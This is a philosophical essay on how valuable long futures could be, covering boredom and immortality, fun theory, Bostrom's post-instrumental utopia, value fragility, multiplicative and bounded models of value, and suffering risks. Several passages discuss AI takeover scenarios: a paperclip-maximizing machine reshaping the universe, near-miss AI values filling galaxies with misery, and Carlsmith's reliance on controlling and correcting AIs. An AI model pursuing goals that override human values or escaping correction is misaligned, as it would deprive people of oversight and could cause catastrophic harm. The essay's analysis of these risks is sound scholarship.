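Even a happy person might eventually have done everything. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that this would happen to anyone who lived long enough. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who took an elixir of life in the sixteenth century and has been 42 for three hundred years. Bored by everything, she refuses another dose and dies.

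Williams explains Elina's boredom by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Some desires assume that life will go on. A man who expects to be alive tomorrow wants breakfast tomorrow, but he may not want to live on for the sake of breakfast. Other desires, which Williams calls categorical, are themselves reasons to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a novel or to see a daughter grow up. A person's character determines which categorical desires she can have, and he thinks that any one character will find only so many things worth doing. Elina ran out of them. She might have changed enough to want entirely new things, but then it is unclear why the old Elina should have cared about the new one's future. On Williams's account, then, an endless life would eventually either become tedious or stop being the same person's life.

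The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures can be repeated without end. A person who does something frightening just to prove that he can has no reason to do it again. But good food, music and sex become enjoyable again after a while, and Fischer thinks someone who spaced them out sensibly could have reason to live forever.

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine recommends rotating activities as a farmer rotates crops, with a few days of physics, then a walk by a stream, dinner with a friend and some piano practice. It also borrows Thomas Nagel's example, in which you choose every Monday between another healthy week and a painless death. The essayist would choose the week every time and says this amounts to choosing to live forever. That conclusion is premature, because Williams predicts that one Monday you will choose death.

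A second argument in the essay is stronger. A passenger on a long flight, with only crosswords and a few bad articles to pass the time, may be very bored, but she doesn't hope that the plane will explode. Similarly, even if a person really has nothing left that she especially wants to achieve, meals and company can make life worth continuing, as they do for an animal.

August Gorman, who is more cautious, argues in *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) that someone who thinks the meaning of a life depends on the life as a whole can't also hold that immortal lives would be recognisably human. This is a problem for Fischer, who wants the immortal person to be much like us.

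Williams's argument bears more on one person's reasons to go on living than on the value of a whole future. If the people of the rich future each live for a thousand years, none of them needs an endless supply of projects. Someone born in the last century of that future can fall in love for the first time, even though trillions of others already have. A civilisation could still run out of discoveries, because a proof or a theory can be new to the world only once.

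### How much fun there is, and what it costs

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees to support his view that growing minds won't run short of fun. He would bet that no chimpanzee can understand a Rubik's Cube, let alone solve one, so humans can enjoy problems that chimpanzees can't, even though they would be bored by tasks that can occupy a chimpanzee for a lifetime. The problems that are fun for a given mind lie between the trivial and the impossible. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy while others come within reach, as group theory does for someone who has solved the Cube.

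Suppose a mind of size N can represent 2^N problems, but the number that are fun grows only as N². Doubling the mind's size would still quadruple the number of fun problems. Yudkowsky thinks that even this slow growth would provide far more fun than anyone could get through before wanting a larger mind. People would outgrow each size of mind having experienced almost none of what it offered, which he considers as much tragedy as a good life needs.

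Yudkowsky also looks to mathematics for a sign that deep ideas never run out. The Busy Beaver problem asks how many steps, at most, a simple computing machine of a given size can run before it stops. For machines with one to four internal states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and for five states the answer is 47,176,870. No single method can calculate the whole series, so each larger machine may call for a new idea. He calls this suggestive, not conclusive, and expects some people to find an eternity of slightly larger machines unexciting. One reader couldn't see why the next arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than the next table leg. The reader has a point, since an endless supply of puzzles could include only a limited number worth caring about.

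Larger minds also need more matter. Yudkowsky had already asked in *Singularity Fun Theory* whether a steady increase in fun might require exponentially more computation. Suppose that a life stays good only if the mind living it doubles in size every century. A human brain has about 10^26 atoms, and the stars and gas of our galaxy have about 10^68, enough for 10^42 brains. Since 10^42 is about 2^140, the mind could double about 140 times, over about 14,000 years, before it used up the galaxy. A second galaxy of the same size would add only one more century. If the mind shared the first galaxy equally with ten billion others, each could keep doubling for about 10,600 years.

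These are subjective years, the time that the mind experiences. The supply might fall short even sooner in calendar years, since light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy and matter can't travel faster than light.

Yudkowsky's figure of 28,000 years comes from similar arithmetic. If life improves by 2% a year, it becomes a thousand times better in about 350 years. He assumes that value grows with the cube of a brain's size, so this improvement takes only ten times as much matter. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, enough for eighty tenfold increases, each taking about 350 years. This count starts from a mind made of a single atom. Starting from a human brain leaves 54 increases, or about 19,000 years.

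These lifespans are short because the mind needs so much extra matter. If it needs only one extra brain's worth each century, the same galaxy can supply it for about 10^44 years. Yudkowsky gives two reasons why minds might need more than that. First, people tend to notice changes in proportion to what they already have, so a gain that delights a small mind might not register with a large one. Second, larger brains form larger memories, which need ever more room. But people also forget, and one reader said he would be satisfied if his fortunes rose and fell at random, provided the swings were big enough, because his memory was too poor for him to get bored.

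If people need exponentially more matter to keep improving, that limits how long one person can improve, but not necessarily how long a civilisation can stay good. A brain that doubles in size every century is 1,024 times its original size after a thousand years, and when its owner dies, someone else can use the matter. This would no longer work if each generation had to start where the last one finished, because demand would grow by a factor of 2^10,000 over a million years.

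### When nobody needs your help

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that superintelligent AI has gone well and solved every practical problem. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody needs human effort for anything. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled "Deep Utopia", explains that this goes much further than losing one's job. Bostrom thinks people could cope with the end of paid work by learning to use their leisure well, through activities such as sport, conversation and the arts. But in a post-instrumental world, even self-improvement takes no effort. Tiny machines condition people's muscles while they sleep, and an AI can write a new language straight into their brains. Mira could spend another eighty years on her theorem, but a machine would already have the proof.

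People could still feel pleasure, and it need not be crude. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, describes walking in the woods at sunrise while feeling the joy of seeing one's first child born and the excitement Einstein felt at his first glimpse of relativity. People could also appreciate art, or scientific truths that others had discovered. Bostrom isn't sure whether a person who lived for a billion years would run out of art. If that happened, he suggests, people could adjust what they find interesting so that they noticed ever finer differences, which is uncomfortably close to Peer's contentment with table legs.

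Bostrom is more hopeful about repetition. He says your 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. He also points out that people already lose some kinds of interest in ordinary life. He tells his imaginary students that his lectures will probably never interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Adults still lead good lives, so a steady fall in novelty doesn't have to make a life bad.

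Purpose is harder to replace. Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would fail one well-known test of a meaningful life, which requires a person's efforts to produce something of value. He replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than we have. They could also take on artificial purposes, such as tasks that an AI designs to stretch them. Or one person could vow to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would spare someone sadness. Alexander finds this gimmicky and prefers purposes that arise naturally, such as trying to win the World Cup for a community that cares about it. Some duties can't be handed to a machine at all, such as remembering a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

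Hammerton finds much of this persuasive but thinks Bostrom leaves his argument unfinished. Bostrom suggests that intense and beautiful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but he never defends a way of weighing one against the other, so nobody can tell whether they would. He also shows that life in utopia could be highly meaningful on his own theory of meaning, but he doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals. Hammerton adds that readers may remain unconvinced that such a remote problem deserves a long book. The first criticism is the most damaging here, because anyone who wants to measure how good Bostrom's utopia would be needs a way to weigh experience against meaning.

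Bernard Suits had given a bolder answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978), arguing that games would fill utopia and that playing them is the ideal way to live. He defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand but agrees to use a club, because the rule makes golf possible. In utopia every obstacle is unnecessary, so someone who builds his own house when he could have one just by asking is playing a game, and so is Mira if she ignores the machine's proof. Suits's hero, the Grasshopper, warns that many people might decide a life of mere games wasn't worth living and start persuading themselves that their work was needed after all.

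Alexander doubts that sport would survive in any case. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she would lift in two years. The gold medal would then go to whichever of the few most gifted athletes never missed a training session for any reason. Knowing the result in advance would probably spoil the contest more for spectators than for athletes, but the contest would still fail Yudkowsky's requirement that a competitor could really lose. Team games would stay unpredictable for longer, since a gust of wind can decide a match.

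Alexander's favourite suggestion in *Deep Utopia* is to set aside places where utopia doesn't apply, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse there really dies. He immediately sees the difficulty of deciding what to do when the climber changes her mind and screams for help. If her climb means something only because nobody will come, then something good once again depends on hardship. But unlike Orwell's poor family, she chose the hardship, and a civilisation could offer that choice without making anyone else suffer.

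### Whether the calm people would miss anything

To value these futures, we have to decide how much a repeated experience is worth. If every cup of tea counts in full, 162,330 cups are worth 162,330 times as much as the first. If each is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total never exceeds the value of a thousand cups at full value, however long the drinker lives. Hedonists will count each cup in full as long as it tastes as good as ever. Fun theorists can accept that for tea but deny it for a puzzle the drinker has already solved. On their view, a future of repeatable pleasures might be worth rather little, even if it needs hardly any matter. A future of constant discovery might be worth far more, but it might also use up all the available galaxies.

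The calm future consists mostly of repeatable pleasures, such as suppers and walks. Its people resemble the wise horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, whom Orwell describes as free from quarrels, insecurity and passion, and apparently rather glad to die when their time comes. He found such a life "hardly worth leading", but he was judging it from outside. The people of the calm future don't miss operas or unsolved problems, and their future wouldn't be calm if they missed them badly. They may have few categorical desires in Williams's sense, but they could still prefer to go on living, just as the bored passenger would still rather land safely.

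But they could lack something without missing it. Suppose one of them, Ines, spends a century in the rich future, where she is spared its agony and learns to sail on Titan, and then has to decide whether to go home. If she would rather stay, Yudkowsky could say that her old life had lacked something, because she now knows both. Gloor could answer that the visit gave her cravings she never had before, much as Parfit's drug does to the addict. Her choice can't settle which of them is right, because she would stay in either case. The calm future has almost nothing wrong with it if we judge by what people miss, but it might rank far below the rich one if we judge by what people would choose after trying both, at least for those spared the agony.

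## How hard is it to bring about a future of great positive value?

The people of the calm future may lack a great deal without feeling its absence. Two arguments lead to the stronger conclusion that nearly all possible futures, including many their inhabitants would love, contain only a tiny part of the value they could have had. Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds would not want the things that make a future good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even free, rich and happy people would probably fall far short of the best future unless somebody tried hard to work out what is best and bring it about.

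### Three minds with one value missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He imagines three minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one.

- The first has no boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.
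- The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, and it has done none of these things.
- The third values everything except experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

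He thinks each of these futures would be worth almost nothing. He claims that more than one value would do this much damage if it were missing, but not that every value would. People who disagree about what is good will judge his cases differently.

| Future | Fun theorist | Hedonist | Someone who counts only suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experience, repeated | nearly worthless | excellent, if it is pleasant enough | flawless, if it is painless |
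| Feelings about nothing real | nearly worthless | as good as the real thing | flawless, if they are painless |
| Discoveries nobody experiences | nearly worthless | worthless | flawless |

So the first two cases support Yudkowsky's conclusion only for people who already accept something like fun theory. A hedonist can agree with him about the third case and still think value is much less fragile than he does.

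The rest of the argument is that human values came from evolution, so a mind with another origin need not share them. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not see that goal as a mistake, because by its own standards it isn't one. If the machine became powerful enough to shape the whole future, it would fill the universe with paperclips, and nobody who wanted anything else would be left.

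Some people find it parochial to want the future to follow human tastes. They can imagine a galaxy of beings unlike us who find great value in goals of their own. Yudkowsky would welcome such a galaxy, even if he could never understand the pleasures or life stories of anyone in it. But he points out that the wish for a strange and varied universe is itself a human value, and only some humans have it. The paperclip machine lacks this value, so it would not produce that galaxy.

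This is a good answer to anyone who expects wonders to appear by themselves, but it is less convincing as an argument that worthwhile futures must descend from *human* values. If another species had evolved to play, raise its young and grieve for its dead, its future might be well worth having too.

### Whether novelty would arise anyway

One critic of Yudkowsky's fragility argument objects that curiosity is useful to almost any agent with a goal. A machine whose goal is to fill galaxies with paperclips must solve hard problems, such as designing probes, preparing for hostile aliens and finding the most efficient way to turn a star into wire. An account of how it solved them might be fascinating.

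But as Yudkowsky argued about boredom, the machine would stop exploring once exploration was no longer useful to it. Suppose it spends ten thousand years on research and the next ten billion years using the best method it found. Only about one year in a million would then contain anything new. That is a tiny fraction of what a future of constant discovery would contain, though it might still be more discovery than in all of human history.

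The more serious problem is that nobody may enjoy the research, since a machine may be able to pursue its goals without feeling anything. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure, so it is hard to be as confident as Yudkowsky that the machine's future would be worthless. But that future would not be good just because curiosity is useful.

Another objection is that Yudkowsky's three minds have no rivals. A mind with competitors can't safely settle into a routine, because the competitors keep changing the problems it faces. Animals provide some evidence for this. Parrots, dogs and humans live fairly long lives in changing surroundings and suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders and sea urchins show no sign of minding inactivity. If artificial minds follow the same pattern, a future with many competing agents would keep producing curious minds.

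However, competition preserves only what helps to win, and much of what people value does not help. Of two civilisations spreading through space, one might stop in each galaxy to build homes and concert halls, while the other burns everything it finds as fuel to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. The second could end up with most of the territory.

Dividing power among many agents isn't enough to make a future good either. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an ecosystem of machines that want staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies. They might trade and fight in complicated ways, but he doubts that this would be much better than a world of paperclips alone. Competition makes it less likely that a single mistake decides everything, but a good future still requires that someone with a share of the power cares about good things.

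### How small a mistake is enough

Carlsmith also discusses researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's three minds differ from humans in very specific ways, since each lacks a whole value. A mind that got bored half as quickly as people do might create a future that most people would love.

Showing that small differences are also dangerous takes a more general argument. The closest Carlsmith has seen is a version of Goodhart's law, which warns that a measure often stops being a good guide once people aim at it. For example, people who walk more tend to be healthier, but someone who tried to take as many steps as physically possible would walk until they collapsed. Similarly, a slightly wrong definition of happiness might match the right one in every familiar case but lead to a terrible outcome when a very powerful mind pursued it to the limit. As Carlsmith says, this doesn't show that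 the definition must be exactly right. We would need to know when the two definitions lead to different outcomes, and how different those outcomes would be.

In 2009 it was natural to picture a programmer writing down an AI's goals and forgetting to include boredom. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models can explain well why people dislike repetition and false friends. But a model that can describe what people value won't necessarily act on it. By 2026, developers could get models to behave well in most conversations, but the good behaviour didn't always carry over to unfamiliar situations, and deciding what to do with a galaxy would be extremely unfamiliar.

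Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Carlsmith criticises one of its central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). His own approach to building AI safely relies on controlling AIs' options as well as their motives. If people can limit what an AI can do and correct it when it goes wrong, its values don't have to be perfect, and the future depends more on the values of the people in control.

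### Whether other people's values would do

That may be little comfort if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with one where everybody lives in an experience machine. These are roughly the first two of Yudkowsky's three disasters. If a mind that wants either future would destroy nearly all value, so would Carlsmith's friends if they had enough power.

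Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought carefully enough, which he calls strong and convenient. Classical and negative utilitarians, for example, often have similar educations and ways of thinking. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss, and negative utilitarians for an empty one. Classical utilitarians might also disagree about which kind of pleasure is best, and each faction would then regard matter devoted to the others' preferred kind as wasted.

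Reading a book or falling in love may slightly change a person's values, so anyone who thinks that every small difference in values is fatal should distrust their own future self as well as other people. Carlsmith presents this conclusion as a reason to question the assumptions behind it. He thinks a great many humans would create something far better than paperclips.

He also suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent with power over everything. People have never all wanted the same thing. They live together partly because they share some values, and partly because laws, rivals and the need to cooperate limit what any of them can do. This is a fair point about how to avoid the worst outcomes, but it leaves open how good the resulting compromise would be.

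### What a common-sense utopia could get wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what would happen if humanity survived and grew rich, but tried no harder than it does today to bring about the best possible future. Their scenario doesn't depend on a machine with alien goals taking over. Their test case is common-sense utopia, a free, peaceful and happy society of a hundred billion people. Many readers will feel that such a world must be at least half as good as the best feasible future. They call a view easygoing if it counts many possible futures as mostly great, and fussy if it counts few of them that way.

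Their case for fussiness begins with past and present moral catastrophes. For most of the time since farming began, people have lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see these things as wrong. Tens of billions of farm animals now live in misery every year, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views see other catastrophes. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers think that most of the world follows the wrong faith.

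These views can't all be right, since some contradict one another. But their variety makes it easier to believe that a society can have a terrible flaw that most of its members don't see. It's less clear whether a *rich* society would keep such flaws. For example, if meat grown without animals became cheaper than meat from farms, factory farming might end without anyone changing their mind about animals.

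Common-sense utopia could have flaws that wealth would not remove. For example, it could be too small. If it leaves other galaxies empty, it may miss the chance to create billions of times as many good lives. Nobody living in it would have reason to complain, because the empty galaxies don't make them worse off.

A future's value also depends on the kind of lives it creates. Suppose a future contains a trillion digital minds, each of which exists for one pleasant hour and has a lifetime wellbeing of 1. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, these minds make the world better by a trillion. On a critical-level view such as Broome's, which subtracts a neutral level from the wellbeing of each life before adding, they make the world worse by a trillion if that level is 2.

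Digital minds raise further problems. If they are owned like any other software, these minds may be much worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffer. Switching one off may be as bad as killing someone. But if they receive full rights, including the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and run society by their own values. That would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values.

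People might also care too little about later generations. Suppose that in 2100 they give each year 2% less weight than the year before. They could then accept a policy that makes 2101 better by one unit and every year from 2300 onwards worse by half a unit, because they would count the total loss as only about 0.44 units. Without the discount, the loss over a million years is almost 500,000 units.

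Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that there is often no safe choice. Turning distant galaxies into nature reserves would please some environmentalists, but it would waste nearly all of the galaxies' potential value if the best use for them is to fill them with flourishing people. Their examples make it very plausible that any given future will look terrible on *some* reasonable view. To conclude that the future would actually be terrible, one must also think that the correct view is demanding. Someone convinced that freedom and happiness are enough can find rather little to worry about in these examples.

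### Multiplying five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw might ruin an otherwise excellent future because the things that matter are multiplied together rather than added. A world of happy, free clones might fall far short because it has no diversity. If a civilisation scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six things that matter, where 1 is perfect, its average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02.

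Their model has five factors. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a high score on one says nothing about the others. The value of a future is

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each factor averages ½ and the factors are independent, so the average value of a future is (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. About three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

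Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of the best feasible future in this model at 0.48, which is the 99.9th percentile. Elsewhere in the same essay, they define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which has a value of about 0.64. A mostly-great future needs half the value of the best feasible one, so using that definition raises the threshold from 0.24 to 0.32 and lowers the share of futures that pass it from about 1.6% to 0.6%. They suggest that a view is fussy if, on that view, the chance of a mostly-great future is less than, say, 1%. Their own example is therefore fussy if they use the 99.99th percentile, but not if they use the 99.9th.

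The assumptions about the factors matter far more. The table uses the 99.99th percentile throughout.

| Assumption | Average value | Best feasible future | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of five independent factors | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Product, but all five factors are always equal | 0.17 | almost 1 | 13% |
| Average of five independent factors | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |
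| Product, but no factor is ever below 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.92 | about 95% |

The second row drops the independence assumption completely, which is too extreme. But a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably also think carefully about population and space, so its scores on these issues should tend to rise and fall together. Some goals conflict, though. For example, giving digital minds more political power may leave less room for human values. On balance, some positive correlation seems likely, and it would make great futures more common than the original model implies.

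The case for multiplying is strongest for things that everything else depends on. If nobody is conscious, a hedonist will value the whole future at zero, however well it scores on everything else. The case is weaker for things like diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a good future to a good life, where one serious problem, such as chronic pain, can leave an otherwise excellent life closer to the median than to the best. That seems right, but a median life is far from worthless. Their comparison therefore supports a view between the first row and the last, in which a flaw does real damage but doesn't destroy almost all the value.

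The absolute gain from improving one factor also depends on how many factors there are. Raising one factor from its average of ½ to a perfect 1 doubles the average value of the future. With five factors, the average rises from 0.03 to 0.06. With a hundred, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹, which is a negligible gain. Shulman makes this objection in a comment on the essay. If value is extremely fragile, there is a great deal to gain in theory, but after any particular improvement many other factors will still be wrong.

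### A few uses of a galaxy may be far better than the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on this model. It starts from linear views, on which a civilisation with twice the resources can create twice as much value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. On these views, at large enough scales, total value is the sum of the values of each region of space, assessed separately.

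Common-sense utopia fails on such a view because of its size alone. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible. Spreading further is not enough, because if each region counts separately, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't know what that arrangement would be. It might be a whole planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

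They expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases are far larger than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and citation counts for scientific papers follow this pattern. They think experiences do too, partly because of what people report about their most intense ones.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there are a thousand ways to use a galaxy, and the best has a value of 1. If the values are evenly spaced from 0.001 to 1, a civilisation that chose at random for each galaxy would get about 0.5 on average. Now suppose instead that the second-best use is worth ½, the third ⅓, and so on down to 1/1,000. Choosing at random would then yield only about 0.0075 on average. Nobody would choose at random, but even a civilisation that spread its galaxies evenly over the ten best uses would get only about 0.29.

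Nobody has measured the value of different ways to use a galaxy, so the distribution of that value may not have a fat tail. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if there is some chance of a fat tail, the distribution that combines both possibilities has one too, because very high values remain possible. This is a good reason to take that possibility seriously when estimating how much value is at stake, but it doesn't make it likely that an ordinary future would fall far short of the best. If the chance of a fat tail is only 10%, there is a 90% chance that many uses of a galaxy come reasonably close to the best.

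Fun theorists have another reason for doubt. On a linear view, the best future is the same thing over and over again, which is very much what Yudkowsky fears from a mind without boredom. He could make the repeated unit as large as a planet, with thousands of years of love affairs and discoveries on it. But if it matters that a discovery is new to the universe and not only to the person who makes it, the second copy of that planet is worth less than the first. Value would then not grow in proportion to resources, and the argument would not apply in this form. (Views that put an upper limit on value escape it too, though Moorhouse and MacAskill think most of them are fussy for other reasons.)

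Even on a linear view, a mostly-great future needs only half the value of the best one. If a hedonist and a fun theorist split the reachable galaxies equally and each used their half perfectly, both could call the result mostly great. With ten groups, each would get about a tenth of what it wanted, plus any value it saw in the other groups' projects.

A narrow target can also be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, uses the example of aeroplanes. Few of the possible ways to shape metal produce a machine that flies, but planes are common because engineers set out to build them. If enough people wanted the best future and could agree on what it was, they might reach it too. Carlsmith's examples suggest that agreeing would be the hard part.

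A future that falls short of the best feasible one need not be a tragedy for anyone. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) that the joy, freedom and discovery in a future with 0.00001 of the best feasible value would be entirely real, and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far.

### Near misses

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a great future is hard to reach because the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially zero value. But on an absolute view, which counts only suffering, zero is the highest possible value, and a universe full of paperclips reaches it as long as nothing in it suffers. That isn't guaranteed, because a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might create minds that suffer if it found them useful as workers.

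On an absolute view, only suffering counts, so common-sense utopia would be worse than the paperclips. Its people are free from "unnecessary suffering" and its animals suffer very little, but a hundred billion people will still have some bad days. Someone who believes in a lexical threshold could welcome common-sense utopia if nobody there suffers severely enough to cross it. Some suffering-focused people object to settling other star systems at all, however fairly humanity divides them, because more inhabited worlds could mean more suffering.

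They have most reason to fear a near miss, a future shaped by values that are almost right. Yudkowsky's three minds produce futures that are pleasant or empty, so the worst outcome among them is the loss of all value. But his list of what a good future needs also includes enjoyable experiences, and a fourth mind might lack only that value. It would want conscious beings who face real challenges, never repeat themselves and care deeply about one another, but it wouldn't mind whether they enjoyed their lives. It might fill the galaxies with people who struggle, lose those they love and can't give up. That future would be far worse than the paperclip machine's, even though the fourth mind's values are closer to the right ones.

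The model with five factors can't represent a future with negative value, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep their argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or can be ignored. Suppose one factor, how good or bad the minds feel, can range from −1 to 1 and is set at −0.5. The other four measure things like how many minds there are and how long they live. If each of those four is 0.1, the future is worth −0.00005. If each is 0.9, it is worth about −0.33. Raising these four factors would improve a good future, but it makes this one worse because the minds are suffering.

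As a result, people could disagree about whether trying to give an AI human values makes the future better or worse. Suppose that without the attempt, there is a 10% chance of a wonderful future with no suffering, a 10% chance of a near miss full of misery, and an 80% chance of paperclips. With it, the chances become 30%, 20% and 50%. If the wonderful future is worth 1, the near miss −0.5 and the paperclips 0, a fun theorist will see the expected value rise from 0.05 to 0.2. Someone who counts only suffering will see only that the risk of disaster has doubled.

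Those percentages are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. The outcome depends largely on which value is missing. An AI that doesn't value consciousness may produce a future without any suffering, while one that doesn't value kindness could produce an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Human values alone could lead to the same result if people create vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer and treat them as property.

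## When does a little suffering spoil a great future?

One can resist the argument that great futures are rare by denying that value keeps growing with size. A view is *bounded* if it sets a limit on how much value any possible world can have, and *unbounded* if it doesn't. If a single happy solar system reaches more than half of that limit, common-sense utopia is a mostly-great future, and a wide range of futures would qualify. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that on most bounded views the range is still tiny, in some cases because a minute amount of suffering is enough to disqualify a future.

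### Why anyone would limit value

The main reason for a limit is that without one, tiny chances of vast value can outweigh almost anything. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good deal, and so does the next swap, which again multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and dies that night.

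Anyone who rejects the result of these swaps must refuse one of them or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that we should make every swap, and timid if it implies that at some point no increase in the prize justifies a tiny extra risk. A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is reckless exactly when it sets no upper limit on value.

The same problem arises for whole futures. There are about 10^22 stars within reach, so on a linear view, a common-sense utopia around one star has about 10^−22 of the value of the best feasible future. A 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is then a hundred quadrillion times as good as a guarantee of that utopia, a ranking many people find absurd.

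A simple bounded view avoids this. Let *x* be the number of star systems as good as common-sense utopia, and let their value be

v(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*)

One good system is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, three are worth 0.875, and no number of them reaches 1. Since nothing can be more than twice as good as one good system, the 0.001% gamble is now far worse than the guarantee.

This formula leads to extreme caution. Ten good systems for certain are worth 0.99902, while a 99.9% chance of 10^22 good systems is worth 0.999. So it would be better to have ten for certain than to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of ending up with none to gain every star within reach. Beckstead and Thomas find such timidity implausible for many goods, but they think recklessness has troubling consequences too. For example, a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any guaranteed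 finite one.

Fun theorists may want a limit for a different reason. In *The Saturation View*, a draft developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill (2026) proposes that a life or experience adds less value the more similar ones already exist. As MacAskill acknowledges, others had already argued that variety matters, including Yudkowsky. On this view, the bliss future would soon stop gaining value from its repeated ten seconds. Because the possible variety is limited, total value has a ceiling, which, as Forethought points out, rules out gambles with a tiny probability and an arbitrarily high expected value. But if the millionth identical agony is also less bad than the first, the view has the problems of any limit on badness. Otherwise, suffering could keep adding to the total badness after joy had stopped adding much value.

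### Counting the rest of the universe

The limit's effect depends heavily on what it applies to. The most natural choice is the value of the whole universe, but humanity's contribution may then be so small that the limit hardly affects it.

Suppose that *x* good galaxies have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1). If the rest of the universe is empty, one good galaxy is worth a half, and 20 billion are worth almost 1. But according to Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, the universe is at least 154 times larger than the part we could ever reach. Suppose aliens have already filled the other three trillion or so galaxies with good things. Humanity can then add only a tiny amount of value, but filling 20 billion galaxies adds about 19.9 billion times as much as filling one. On a linear view, it would add 20 billion times as much. The two results are so close because the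 value curve is almost straight over that range.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument doesn't work for every curve. On 1 − 2^(−*x*), the next good system covers half of the remaining distance to the limit, however many already exist, so distant aliens make no difference to how we should compare our options. The argument works only if the curve straightens out as the total grows, as *x*/(*x* + 1) does.

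Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result about views on which average wellbeing matters. Suppose a million animals have an average wellbeing of 0. Adding ten people at 50 raises the average by about 0.0005, and adding twenty raises it by about 0.001. So if the rest of the population is large enough, even someone who cares only about the average should value extra people almost in proportion to their number. The population is large even without aliens. By a conservative estimate, at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10^10 people alive today.

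One can keep the limit relevant by applying it to the *difference* humanity makes and ignoring how much value exists elsewhere. But this can favor a plan that is worse for the universe. Suppose aliens have either no good star systems or two, with equal probability.

- Plan A adds one good system in either case, so the universe ends up with one or three.
- Plan B adds 3.1 systems if the aliens have none and destroys 0.9 if they have two, so the universe ends up with 3.1 or 1.1.

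Plan B offers slightly better totals than plan A at the same odds. But if we apply 1 − 2^(−*x*) to the difference humanity makes, and treat a loss as being as bad as an equal gain is good, plan A is worth 0.5 and plan B only about 0.21. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that this kind of problem arises when people are risk-averse about the difference they make. *Better difference-making views* suggests sorting each plan's outcomes before comparing them, which would put plan B ahead by 0.1 in both the better and the worse case. Another proposal is to stop treating inaction as the baseline, but then the comparison between two options often depends on whether a third is available.

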